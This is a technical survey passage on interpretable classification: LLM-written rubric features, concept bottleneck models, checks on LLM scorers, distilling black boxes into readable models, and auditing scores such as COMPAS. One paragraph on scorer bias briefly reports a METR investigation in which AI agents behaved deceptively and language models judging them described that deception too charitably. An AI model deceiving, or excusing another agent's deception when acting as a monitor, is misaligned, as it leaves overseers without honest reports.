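In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) have a language model revise a list of ten questions, which they call a rubric. After each round, the language model receives data on which classes the predictor confused, how often each question got a "yes" in each class, and how accuracy changed when each question was removed. It keeps the questions with the largest weights and replaces the weak ones. The new rubric replaces the old one only if it raises accuracy in cross-validation, which tests the predictor on parts of the training data left out of fitting. The language model also receives recently rejected rubrics so that it doesn't propose them again.

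If two questions always get the same answer, removing only one changes nothing, so both can look unnecessary in the removal test even when removing both would lose the main signal.

*LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (Barlier and Skrlj, 2026) combines text with ordinary columns such as price and date. Each feature takes one of a few named values instead of yes or no. For example, a review's depth can range from "barely substantive" to "very detailed". A strong model, GPT-5.4, proposes about 90 feature definitions per round, and a cheap one, GPT-4.1-nano, applies them to every row. As feedback, GPT-5.4 receives pairs of examples that the predictor ranked in the wrong order. If the predictor gave a 35% chance of success to a crowdfunding project that succeeded and 62% to one that failed, GPT-5.4 has to propose a feature that separates them. A greedy search then keeps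 at most ten features.

With this feedback, the search took three rounds on book reviews and four on crowdfunding projects to pass the level that a search without it reached in 15. The final advantage in AUROC on book reviews was only 0.005, so the feedback mainly speeds up the search. The head is an ensemble of decision trees too large to work through by hand. A builder who wants a readable predictor would have to refit a simpler head on the same features and measure how much performance drops.

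Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, show the language model only two items at a time. It describes how they differ and which is stronger on each point, and a further call groups the descriptions into shared features. A statistical model then estimates a score for every item on every feature. If Δ is the first item's score minus the second's, the model assumes

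P(the language model mentions the feature) = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)

P(it favours the first item, given a mention) = σ(Δ + β)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The first formula makes a mention more likely as the gap grows in either direction, and γ allows for features that the language model mentions unusually often or rarely. With γ at −2, it mentions a feature 21% of the time when two items are equal and 73% of the time when they differ by 3. β captures a preference for whichever item comes first. With β at 0.3 and a gap of 1, the stronger item wins 79% of the time when it comes first and 67% when it comes second. Estimating β separately keeps this preference out of the scores.

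Arnaudo and colleagues tested the method on 200 artificial cover letters with 16 planted features, such as years of experience. The method recovered all 16, while GPT-5.4 found 13 when given all the letters at once. The method's comparisons cost $3.45, while the direct request to GPT-5.4 cost $0.26. A filter that dropped features with unreliable scores cut the list from 32 to 21, of which 16 each tracked a single planted feature.

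The advantage is much less clear on real data. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The task is to predict which of two replies changed the poster's mind, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Predictor | Number of inputs | Accuracy on 800 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made features from earlier research | 3,205 | 63.8% |
| Features from pairwise comparisons, filtered | 16 | 62.1% |
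| Text embedding | 3,072 | 61.6% |
| Features proposed without seeing any data | 16 | 61.3% |
| Features proposed from a sample of exchanges | 42 | 59.9% |
| Length of the reply | 1 | 59.3% |
| Language model asked directly | – | 56.9% |

The 95% intervals extend about three points either way, so they overlap for most of the rows. Sixteen readable features did about as well as thousands of unreadable ones, but reply length alone came within three points of them. Features that the language model proposed without seeing any data came within one point. Such a list is a useful control, as random phrases are for images, because searching the data is worthwhile only if it beats the list.

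### Ten questions about a credit report

Butler and colleagues also tried their method on HELOC, a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO about applicants for loans secured on their homes. The task is to classify each applicant as "at risk" of default or not. The researchers turned each row of the table into text, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, both wrote and answered the questions. The final rubric is shown below, lightly reworded, with the average size of each weight.

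| Question | Weight (absolute value) |
|---|---|
| Is the revolving burden above 40? | 0.652 |
| Are there fewer than 15 satisfactory trades? | 0.539 |
| Was the last "illegal trade" within the past 12 months? | 0.505 |
| Are fewer than 90% of trades "legal"? | 0.399 |
| Was the first trade under 100 months ago, with 3 or more new ones in the last year? | 0.374 |
| Do 2 or more banks have a high ratio? | 0.314 |
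| Was more than 1 trade "insolvent" for over 60 days? | 0.285 |
| Were there 3 or more inquiries in 6 months, with 25 or fewer trades in total? | 0.131 |
| Are there 5 or fewer trades in total, with 2 or more new ones in the last year? | 0.088 |
| Is the instalment burden above 85? | 0.050 |

A "trade" is a credit account, and revolving burden compares card balances with their limits. "Illegal" probably means "delinquent", since the original data record late payments, not crimes. An applicant told that a recent "illegal trade" had counted against them would be badly misled, so readable features also need plain, correct wording.

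The published weights have no signs, but every question describes something that sounds risky. If every yes raises the odds of "at risk", a yes to the first question multiplies those odds by e^0.652, or about 1.9, and a yes to the first two multiplies them by e^1.191, or about 3.3. A credit officer can check both answers against the report and dispute them.

| Method | HELOC accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 asked directly | 50.7% |
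| Logistic regression on word features | 62.3% |
| First rubric, before any revision | 65.3% |
| Final rubric | 69.0% |

When asked directly, the model labelled 81% of a balanced test set "at risk". On 100 applicants, half of them risky, an accuracy of 51% would mean that it gave this label to about 41 of the 50 risky applicants and 40 of the 50 sound ones, so the label barely depended on whether an applicant was risky. Butler and colleagues argue that overall accuracy hides such a failure and readable features expose it, but counting the predictions in each class is enough to expose it in any classifier.

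The 18-point gap is large, but the comparison is uneven because the rubric's head learned from 400 labelled cases and asking directly used none. The study also tested only one language model, and a stronger one might do better when asked directly. The 3.7 points gained by revising the rubric could be due to chance, as each of the three test sets had only 100 cases. On news topics, where the categories need no explanation, asking directly did better, scoring 89.7% against 81.3% for the final rubric.

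Butler and colleagues count 5,010 language model calls for training, with one call for each of 500 cases in each of ten rounds, plus ten calls to write the rubrics. Their experiments ran 15 rounds, which would take 7,515 calls by the same count. After training, each new applicant takes one call, which answers all ten questions.

Even that call is unnecessary for this rubric, because every question is a threshold on columns of a table, which a spreadsheet formula could check for free and without mistakes. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a method that uses code in place of such calls. In each round, a language model reads up to 100 labelled examples and writes one rule as a short Python function. The program then checks the rule on all the training data, gives it a weight, and draws the next sample to favour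 cases that the rules so far get wrong. The finished predictor adds up the weights of the rules that apply, without calling a language model.

Their HELOC results offer only a rough comparison for the 69.0%, because the test cases differ from those of Butler and colleagues. With only 250 training rows, a conventional method that adds up 15 one-question decision trees was 69.4% accurate, and the basic version of CLIPPER was 68.8% accurate. With 1,200 rows, the best conventional method reached 71.6% and the best version of CLIPPER 70.4%. These results give no sign that a language model improves accuracy on this table. A language model clearly does improve accuracy on text, where CLIPPER's average error across five datasets with 750 training examples each was 14.8%, against 21.3% for the best conventional method.

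### Putting the concepts inside the network

Asking a language model about each concept in each text separately becomes impractical on large datasets. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculate that scoring 560,000 texts on 476 concepts would take 267 million calls. They instead train a language model, called CB-LLM, to compute all the concept scores itself. Their method adapts the label-free concept bottleneck model, which was designed for images. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and a sentence-embedding model replaces CLIP for scoring the texts on these concepts. The main addition is a correction step, which sets a training score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text's true label. The language model's concept layer then learns to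 reproduce the corrected scores, and a sparse linear head predicts the class from the layer's outputs.

| Model | Film reviews (SST2) | Yelp reviews | News topics (AG News) | Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without the correction | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| CB-LLM with the correction | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Concepts labelled by a language model | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
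| Fine-tuned black box (RoBERTa) | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

With the correction, CB-LLM comes within 0.6 points of the black box on all four datasets and slightly beats it on two. Without the correction, it does worse on three of them than concepts labelled by a language model, even though that model labelled only 1,000 texts per dataset. Sun and colleagues describe the uncorrected version as significantly better, which is inconsistent with their own results.

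The correction also makes the concept scores hard to trust. Suppose a positive review praises the lobster but calls the bill outrageous. "Overpriced" belongs to the negative class, so its score becomes zero, and the network is trained to treat the review as having no complaint about the price. To reproduce such scores on new text, the network in effect has to predict the class first and then adjust the concept scores to match. Much of the reported accuracy may therefore come from leakage.

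Human raters judged how well each concept matched its highest-scoring texts, and gave CB-LLM an average of 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for the version labelled by a language model. This test can't detect the problem with the lobster review, because that review would never be among the top texts for "overpriced". In another experiment, Sun and colleagues deleted "overpriced" from the Yelp model, which changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews complained of high prices. In the other 21%, the score may have stood for general dissatisfaction instead of price.

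In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) train a network that learns its own concepts at several layers instead of using a list written in advance. A language model then names the concepts from the texts that activate them. Ranjbar et al. delete the concepts that most support a prediction and compare the effect with deleting the same number at random. A larger effect from the targeted deletion shows that the prediction head uses those concepts, but not that their names are right.

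### Testing the answers

Butler and colleagues recommend validating the language model's answers separately from the predictor's final accuracy. A builder should check for at least four faults, using a different test for each.

A language model may guess the outcome instead of scoring the feature if the question restates the prediction task. McInerney and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths in hospital with the question "Is the patient at risk of death?" Questions that a reader can settle from the record, such as whether the heart is enlarged, are safer. But the record may also reveal the outcome. Many of their X-ray reports stated the finding that the predictor had to predict, and a scorer that reads "edema" may then answer yes to every question about fluid.

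To test for this, a person who doesn't know the outcomes can answer the same question for a sample of cases. The builder then takes the cases where the person said no and compares how often the scorer said yes for each outcome:

P(scorer says yes | person says no, bad outcome) and P(scorer says yes | person says no, good outcome)

Suppose a person finds no complaint about the price in 80 emails, half of them from customers who later cancelled. If the scorer finds a complaint in 10 of the 40 emails from customers who cancelled but in only 2 of the other 40, its mistakes are correlated with the outcome. The scorer may be using cues about the outcome, or borderline complaints might be more common among customers who cancel. To check, the builder can delete sentences that reveal the outcome, such as "please close my account", and ask the scorer again. Its answer about the price should stay the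 same. For a table, the builder can show the scorer only the columns that the question mentions.

McInerney and colleagues' radiologist relabelled 50 reports for all 105 questions, but some features were absent from all 50, so the sample couldn't show whether the model would detect them. Sampling separately from the scorer's "yes" and "no" answers helps include cases of rare features. Fifty cases also give only a rough error rate, since 5 mistakes are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 22%.

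The language model's answers can change with a new wording or model version, while the head's weights stay the same. They may change even when the same definitions are used again. *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (Wang, 2026) used a language model to score customer-service dialogues from 0 to 4 on ten features, with written standards for each score. The features predicted what customers wanted much better than word counts did, though on only 54 test dialogues. Scoring the dialogues again with the chosen definitions changed the loss on the development set from 0.76 to 0.63, even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

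Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, read the probabilities of the possible answers instead of sampling one, which makes scores repeatable with the same model. It doesn't help when the provider replaces the model. A builder should therefore record the exact version, and rescore a fixed sample with reworded questions and with a second model before any change. Raw agreement can mislead when a feature is rare, so Cohen's kappa is a better measure:

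κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two scorers each mark 5% of cases as yes, they would agree on 90.5% of cases by chance. Agreement of 92% then gives a κ of only 0.16, where 1 is perfect. Counting how many final predictions change also helps, since an unstable answer has little effect on them if its weight is small. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate how reliable each machine-made label is and use that estimate when training the concept model.

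**The questions overlap.** Three of the questions in the HELOC rubric seem to concern late or missed payments. When questions overlap, the head can divide the weight among them in many ways, so each looks less important than the fact they share. A table of correlations between the answers shows the overlap. For m questions, the participation ratio turns it into an effective number of questions:

m² / (sum of all m² squared correlations, including each question with itself)

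Two uncorrelated questions count as 4/2 = 2 independent questions. If their correlation is 0.9, they count as 4/(2 + 2 × 0.81) ≈ 1.1, so the second question adds very little. Arnaudo and colleagues applied a version of this measure, corrected for noise, to the ChangeMyView features. The 16 features that the language model proposed without data counted as about four independent ones, while 16 from the comparisons counted as six to eight, depending on the scoring method. A builder can merge questions that are strongly correlated, refit the head, and check that accuracy hasn't dropped.

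**The scorer can be biased.** Kumar and colleagues cite an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving AI agents. The investigators found that language models tended to describe the agents' deceptive behaviour too charitably, and the investigators used simple text-matching rules to classify messages. A second language model may share such a bias, so agreement between two models doesn't show that the scores are unbiased. The builder can use human labels to compare the scorer's error rates across groups, or change only a name, pronoun or dialect in a text and see whether the answer changes.

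These tests check the scorer, but the records may also be biased. In McInerney and colleagues' X-ray model, a sign of air around the lung counted against a diagnosis of partial lung collapse, although it should count in favour. They suspect that radiologists who find air around the lung, which is more urgent, often don't report the partial collapse. The head would learn this pattern even if the scorer answered every question correctly, so someone who knows how the records were produced also has to read the weights.

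## Distilling a black box into a sparse or additive model

People already understand features such as the columns of a loan application or a language model's answers to plain questions. If a black box uses such features, a builder can distil it directly into a readable model.

### The objective

Let B(x) be the black box's output for input x, and s a candidate readable model. Distillation looks for the s that minimises

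(1/n) Σᵢ (s(xᵢ) − B(xᵢ))² + λ × complexity(s)

The first term is the average squared difference between the two models' outputs, and λ sets how heavily complexity is penalized. If complexity is the number of leaves in a tree and λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it cuts the average squared difference by more than 0.01.

The inputs need no outcome labels, so a builder can use any cases that resemble those the model will be used on. Cases from the black box's training data need care, because a model that has memorised its labels returns scores close to those labels. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) avoids this by splitting the data into folds and scoring each fold using only the labels in the others. Its black box is a tabular foundation model, a pretrained network that predicts new rows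 of a table from labelled examples. The method fits one sparse linear model to the foundation model's predicted probabilities, then corrects it for each new case with a second linear model fitted to the remaining errors on similar rows. Over 386 evaluations, the combination scored 1.1 percentage points below the foundation model. However, the combination's weights differ from case to case, and the foundation model still has to run to find the similar rows.

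Outputs are best recorded as scores instead of yes or no. Two applicants with scores of 0.51 and 0.98 both become "yes" after rounding, so the surrogate can't learn from the difference between them. The choice between probabilities and log-odds also matters. If two risk factors each add 2 to the log-odds, starting from a probability of 0.50, either one alone raises the probability to 0.88, and both together raise it to 0.98. The effects add up on the log-odds scale, but a surrogate that added the two increases in probability would predict 1.26. However, log-odds exaggerate differences between tiny probabilities, so a surrogate fitted to them may use its complexity to distinguish cases that nobody would decide differently.

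The builder also has to choose a form:

| Form | Usual measure of complexity | What it represents badly |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear model | number of nonzero weights | bends and interactions |
| Additive curves | number of curves and pairwise terms | interactions among several features |
| Decision tree | depth or number of leaves | smooth trends and long sums |
| Rule list | number of rules or conditions | gradual changes in the score |

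Vidal and Ferry note that a single decision tree is rarely competitive on complex tasks, although several studies gained a few points of accuracy by searching for the best tree overall instead of choosing one split at a time. They also describe scoring systems, which are sparse linear models with small whole-number weights that a doctor can add up by hand.

### When the black box is the better teacher

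A surrogate has to imitate the black box, but a replacement can be fit to either the black box's scores or the true outcomes.

A black box's scores are less noisy than recorded outcomes. If an applicant has a 10% chance of defaulting, the recorded outcome is 0 or 1, and its average squared distance from 0.10 is 0.09. If the black box gives this applicant a score of 0.12, the squared distance is only 0.0004. With few labelled cases, a readable model can therefore learn more from the scores than from the outcomes.

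This advantage disappears as labels accumulate. Let p(x) be the true probability of the outcome y. Then

E[(y − s(x))²] = E[(y − p(x))²] + E[(p(x) − s(x))²]

The first term on the right doesn't depend on s, so with unlimited data, training on outcomes finds the readable model closest to the truth, while distillation finds the one closest to B, including B's mistakes. Distillation is therefore most useful when labels are scarce or noisy, unlabelled cases are plentiful and the black box is accurate. Either method can produce the more accurate model. TREPAN's distilled tree was more accurate than a directly trained one, but Eshbaugh's distilled linear model was less accurate.

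A builder should always compare the distilled model with a readable model trained directly on the true outcomes. Kumar and colleagues compared 12 such learners on eight tabular datasets. The strongest was SLIPPER, which adds up weighted rules, followed by CORELS, which searches for the best ordered list of rules. If one of these is as accurate as the distilled model, the black box has not improved the distilled model's accuracy.

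### What an additive model loses

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. To see what this leaves out, take a function f of two features and split it into four parts:

- f₀ is the average of f
- f₁(x₁) is the average of f with x₁ held fixed, minus f₀
- f₂(x₂) is the average of f with x₂ held fixed, minus f₀
- f₁₂(x₁, x₂) is the remainder, f − f₀ − f₁ − f₂

The middle two terms are single-feature effects, and the last is the interaction. With more features, the same procedure produces a term for each pair, each group of three, and so on.

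If x₁ and x₂ are independent, the interaction averages zero at every fixed value of x₁ and at every fixed value of x₂. It is therefore uncorrelated with every curve in a single feature, and for any additive surrogate s,

E[(f − s)²] = E[(f₀ + f₁ + f₂ − s)²] + E[f₁₂²]

Setting s = f₀ + f₁ + f₂ makes the first term zero. The second term doesn't depend on s, so the best additive surrogate omits exactly the interaction.

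For example, let f = a + b + 0.5ab, where a and b are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. When a is 1, f averages (2.5 − 0.5)/2 = 1, and when a is −1, it averages −1, so the effect of a is a. The same holds for b. The best additive fit is therefore a + b, which leaves out the interaction, 0.5ab.

| a | b | f | a + b | f above −0.25? | a + b above −0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
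| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | no | yes |
| −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | no | yes |
| −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 | no | no |

The variance of f is 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, of which the additive fit a + b explains 2, or 89%. Yet with a cut-off at −0.25, the two models give different decisions in two of the four cases. Explained variance doesn't measure this disagreement, so decisions need a separate check. Here, raising the surrogate's cut-off to 1 would restore full agreement, because a + b puts the four cases in the same order as f. Changing the cut-off doesn't restore full agreement when an interaction changes the order.

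Adding a term for the pair recovers f completely. But 20 features have 190 pairs, so a model that includes them all is no longer easy to read.

### Correlated features allow rival sets of curves

When features are correlated, their individual effects and interactions no longer separate cleanly. If x₂ always equals x₁, the interaction x₁x₂ is the same as x₁², which a single curve can represent. For two jointly normal features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the best sum of one curve per feature explains a share 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²)² of the variance of x₁x₂. This share is 0% when ρ is 0, 64% when it is 0.5, and 99% when it is 0.9. The surrogate then matches the black box better, but its curve for x₁ partly describes the joint effect of x₁ and x₂.

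Correlation also makes the curves ambiguous. Adding any curve t to the one for x₁ and subtracting it from the one for x₂ changes the output by t(x₁) − t(x₂), which is close to zero whenever the two features are nearly equal. For example, if the black box computes 3x₁ + x₂, and the features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the surrogate 4x₂ explains about 98.9% of the variance without using x₁. A sparsity penalty encourages this kind of solution, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the black box doesn't use x₁.

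If the builder can query the black box, changing x₁ while holding x₂ fixed reveals the weights of 3 and 1. But such inputs may never occur in practice, and a black box can behave strangely on them. Without queries, the builder can refit the surrogate on resampled data to see whether the curves keep their shape, or report the combined effect of a group of correlated features.

Local surrogates, which imitate the black box only near one case, are ambiguous in the same way. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) observe in *EXPLAINREDUCE* that many local models often fit the same case about equally well, and they use this redundancy to produce a short summary. Their method generates hundreds of local models, then repeatedly adds the one that approximates the most new cases to within a chosen error. This greedy search covers at least 63% as many cases as the best possible set of the same size.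 On many problems, as few as five linear models were enough to emulate the black box, though a different five with other weights might have done as well.

### maidrr: a price table for car insurance

Most insurers have to document their prices for a regulator. They often use a generalised linear model (GLM) in which each category of each feature multiplies the expected number of claims by a fixed factor. In *When stakes are high*, Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020) developed maidrr, a procedure that chooses the categories using a gradient boosting machine (GBM), a black box that adds up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of small trees.

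For each feature, maidrr sets the feature to one value for every policyholder, leaves everything else unchanged, and averages the black box's predictions. Repeating this for every value gives the feature's partial dependence. It then merges values with similar averages into k groups, choosing k to minimise

Σ w_q (z_q − z̃_q)² + λ log₁₀ k

Here z_q is the average prediction at value q, z̃_q is the average for its group, and w_q is the share of policyholders with that value. Suppose three equally common types of car have average predictions of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.20 claims, and λ is 0.001. The objective is 0.0020 with one group, 0.0003 with two and 0.0005 with three, so maidrr merges the first two types. A feature whose values all fall into one group drops out of the model. The procedure groups the strongest pairwise interactions in a similar way, then fits the GLM to the true claims.

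On one dataset, the table starts from 0.09 claims a year for an older man in a medium-risk region with no limit on driving distance. A limit of 8,000 km multiplies this rate by 0.47, giving about 0.04. Being a woman multiplies the starting rate by 1.72. EU rules no longer allow insurers to use sex in their prices, and anyone reading the table can see that factor and remove it.

Henckaerts and colleagues compared maidrr with two ordinary surrogates fitted to the GBM's outputs. The table gives averages over six car-insurance datasets. Accuracy loss is the percentage by which a model's Poisson deviance, an error measure for counts, exceeds the GBM's.

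| Model | Accuracy loss | R² against the GBM |
|---|---|---|
| maidrr | 0.64% | 0.90 |
| Decision tree, at most four levels | 1.97% | 0.78 |
| Linear model | 4.79% | 0.75 |

The loss of 0.64% is weak evidence of a good surrogate, because whether a particular driver has an accident is mostly chance, and even a poor model's deviance can be within a few per cent of a good one's. On the largest dataset, the linear surrogate reproduced only 30% of the variation in the GBM's predictions but lost only 6.35% in accuracy. On the same data, maidrr lost 0.92% and reproduced 78% of the variation. The main text also describes no separate test set for these figures.

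Surprisingly, maidrr imitated the GBM better than two models fitted to the GBM's outputs, even though maidrr was fitted to actual claims. This is probably because its form is more flexible and can capture nonlinear effects and interactions. Fitting maidrr's categories to the GBM's outputs would show whether the choice of target made any difference.

Partial dependence can mislead when features are correlated, because it averages over unrealistic combinations such as a heavy car with a tiny engine. Henckaerts and colleagues therefore compared it with accumulated local effects, an alternative designed for correlated features, on vehicle weight, value, speed, horsepower and age. The curves had very similar shapes and differed mainly by vertical shifts where data were scarce. These shifts matter little because maidrr uses the curves only for grouping.

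### Distill-and-Compare: auditing a score without querying it

An outside auditor often has only a file of past cases with their scores and outcomes. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, designed a method for this situation. They fit two additive models with pairwise terms to the same cases. The mimic model learns the recorded scores by minimising squared difference, and the outcome model learns what actually happened. Because both are sums of curves, the auditor can subtract them feature by feature:

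difference for feature j = curve in the mimic model − curve in the outcome model

A positive difference at age 19, for example, means the score assigns more risk to 19-year-olds than the outcomes support. The two models must be on the same scale, so Tan and colleagues first transform any score that doesn't rise linearly with the log-odds of the outcome. They also refit both models on many splits of the data to get confidence intervals for the differences.

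They checked the method on two scores whose workings were partly known. The first was a published formula for judging whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon, which adds 3 points for one circumstance and 1 for each of two others. The mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The second was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police said they used eight of the 16 available features, and the mimic model gave importance only to those.

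The results were less clear for COMPAS, a proprietary score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. The mimic and outcome models agreed on the effect of prior offences. But the mimic model assigned more risk to African Americans, and less to white defendants, than the outcomes supported. It also assigned low risk to people aged 18 and 19, whose risk was highest in the outcome model.

These differences are hard to attribute to COMPAS itself, because no model imitated it well. The table shows the typical error (RMSE) of each kind of mimic model:

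| Score and its range | Linear | Curves | Curves and pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 1 to 10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club loans, 2 to 36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police, 0 to 500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |

A random forest, which averages many trees, can represent complicated interactions. On the Lending Club score, single-feature curves alone were nearly as accurate as the forest, so an additive explanation loses little accuracy. On the Chicago score, the forest was clearly more accurate than curves with pairwise interactions, which suggests interactions among three or more features. On COMPAS, even the forest was typically off by two points on a ten-point scale.

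Tan and colleagues suspected that the file lacked features that COMPAS uses. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic and outcome models should make large errors on the same people. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores. Adding 3,000 people with scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the mimic's error only from 2.00 to 1.98, so a shortage of data was not the main problem. The race curve can absorb the effect of any missing feature correlated with race, so the race result is a reason to investigate COMPAS further but doesn't establish that COMPAS takes race as an input.

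### Phrase weights from a language model

For text, the natural additive model gives each word or short phrase a weight and adds them up. Most three-word phrases appear only once in a training set, too rarely to learn a weight for each. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, address this with Aug-Linear. It uses a language model to turn each phrase separately into an embedding φ, a list of numbers of fixed length, and learns one weight vector w from the true labels:

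score = w · (φ(phrase₁) + φ(phrase₂) + …) = w · φ(phrase₁) + w · φ(phrase₂) + …

Each phrase has a single fixed weight, w · φ(phrase). After training, the builder can store these weights in a dictionary and discard the language model. This method is related to distillation, but the black box supplies features instead of target scores.

Embedding whole phrases also keeps some interactions between words. In a model of film reviews, "not bad" had a positive weight although "not" and "bad" were both negative. The model loses interactions between words that are further apart than the phrase length. A model trained only on one- and two-word phrases could still assign weights to three-word phrases, and those weights had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human ratings. Weights learned directly from three-word phrases had a correlation of 0.49.

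Across four datasets, Aug-Linear averaged 87.7% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for the best ordinary additive model and 92.9% for BERT, a language model fine-tuned on each task. Singh and colleagues also tried using Aug-Linear only where its confidence was high and BERT elsewhere. When Aug-Linear handled half the cases, average accuracy fell by only about half a point, though the harder cases, which went to BERT, remained unexplained.

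### AsymMirai: rebuilding a model around one idea

A weighted sum of pixels would be unreadable, so distilling an image model requires a guess about what the model uses. The network Mirai predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from four mammogram views, two of each breast. One part extracts features from each view, and a transformer, a second large network, combines them. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) gave Mirai examinations in which mirrored images made the two breasts identical. Mirai consistently predicted low risk, even when the images showed lesions that needed attention. Perfectly symmetrical examinations don't occur in practice, but the result suggested that Mirai relies on differences between the left and right breasts.

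AsymMirai keeps Mirai's feature extractor but replaces the transformer with a comparison of the left and right breasts. It subtracts the extracted features at matching places, finds the window with the largest difference in each type of view, and averages the two differences. A radiologist can see these windows on the mammogram, and in several false alarms they showed the cause, such as an implant or a badly positioned breast. The features remain opaque, so the radiologist can see where the breasts differ but not which property of the tissue produced the score.

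| AUROC on screening mammograms | AsymMirai | Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer within 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Cancer within 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Cancer within 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The gaps are statistically significant. The correlation between the two models' scores was about 0.7, so a linear function of AsymMirai's score accounts for only about half the variation in Mirai's. Left-right difference is therefore an important part of what Mirai uses, but far from all of it. The main text doesn't state whether AsymMirai was trained to predict Mirai's scores or cancer diagnoses, which makes it harder to tell how far it was meant to imitate Mirai rather than replace it.

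Donnelly and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.92 for cancer within three years among 183 patients for whom the window stayed in nearly the same place between examinations. This analysis came after the main results, and the group was small and unusually healthy. At five years the group had shrunk to 59 patients, five of whom had developed cancer.

### Converting a forest into one tree exactly

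All these models approximate the black box, but an ensemble of trees can be converted exactly into a single tree. *Born again trees*, a 1996 report by Breiman and Shang, introduced the approximate version, which *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) describes as finding the tree that best represents a model's predictions under a given distribution of inputs. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) instead looks for the smallest tree that gives the same answer as the ensemble on every possible input.

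The splits in all the trees together divide the input space into boxes, and the ensemble's answer is constant within each box. For a region made of such boxes, the smallest possible depth is

depth(region) = 0 if every box has the same answer; otherwise 1 + the smallest value, over all possible splits, of max(depth(left part), depth(right part))

The algorithm stores the result for each region so it never solves the same region twice. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every ensemble, and computing time grows exponentially with the number of features.

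On six datasets, random forests of ten small trees averaged 51 leaves in total. The minimum-depth single trees that exactly reproduced these forests averaged 567 leaves, ranging from 20 to 2,279. Trees built to minimise the number of leaves instead of depth still averaged 227.

For example, suppose nine trees each test a different yes-or-no feature, and the majority decides. The forest has 18 leaves, and a person can apply it by counting votes until one side has five. A single tree can't merge paths that have the same vote count, so it needs a separate path for every order of answers that settles the vote, which takes 252 leaves. Converting this sum of votes into a tree therefore makes it harder to read. A decision diagram, which Vidal and Ferry describe as a tree whose branches can merge again, can combine those paths and needs only 25 decision nodes.

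The exact tree must also match the forest on inputs that never occur, such as a pregnant man. Vidal and colleagues therefore tried removing every split with no training cases on one side. This cut the average number of leaves from 567 to 33, while accuracy went from 80.4% to 80.3%. On credit data from FICO, the tree shrank from 71 leaves to 16 with accuracy unchanged at 69.7%. However, the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest on a new applicant who falls in a region with no training cases, so an auditor who needs certainty about unusual cases has to keep the larger tree.

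## Measuring what readability costs in accuracy

A readable predictor usually gives up some accuracy, but published figures for the loss depend heavily on what the predictor is compared with. The cost of readability is the accuracy of a well-trained black box minus the accuracy of the readable model. If the readable model is built on a frozen network, a linear probe on the same representation splits this cost in two:

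black box − readable model = (black box − probe) + (probe − readable model)

The accuracy gap between the black box and the probe comes from freezing the network and using a linear head, and the gap between the probe and the readable model comes from using the concepts. If the black box scores 90%, the probe 87% and the readable model 85%, the concepts account for two of the five points lost.

### A fair comparison

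A fair test gives every model the same backbone and training data. It reports a linear probe and a fully trained black box, fixes how many concepts each decision may use, and repeats the training with several random seeds. It also includes test data that differ from the training data in a known way. Leaving out any of these can flatter the readable model:

| Left out | The flattering comparison | The missing figure |
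|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | Sammani and colleagues' word-based model scores 86.4% on ImageNet, and the older network behind the label-free CBM scores 76.1% | The newer network they converted scores 87.5% |
| Linear probe | On the action dataset UCF-101, LaBo's phrases score 84.6% and random phrases 79.2% | A probe scores 95.0% |
| Full black box | Aug-Linear averages 87.7% on text, and the best ordinary additive model 83.4% | Fine-tuned BERT averages 92.9% |
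| Limit on concepts | A label-free CBM scores 48.3% on Places365, and the original network 48.6% | With about 30 weights per class, the CBM scores 43.7% |
| Several seeds | The best of three runs of ECBM, a joint design, would score about 83% | The average of ten runs is 74.0% |
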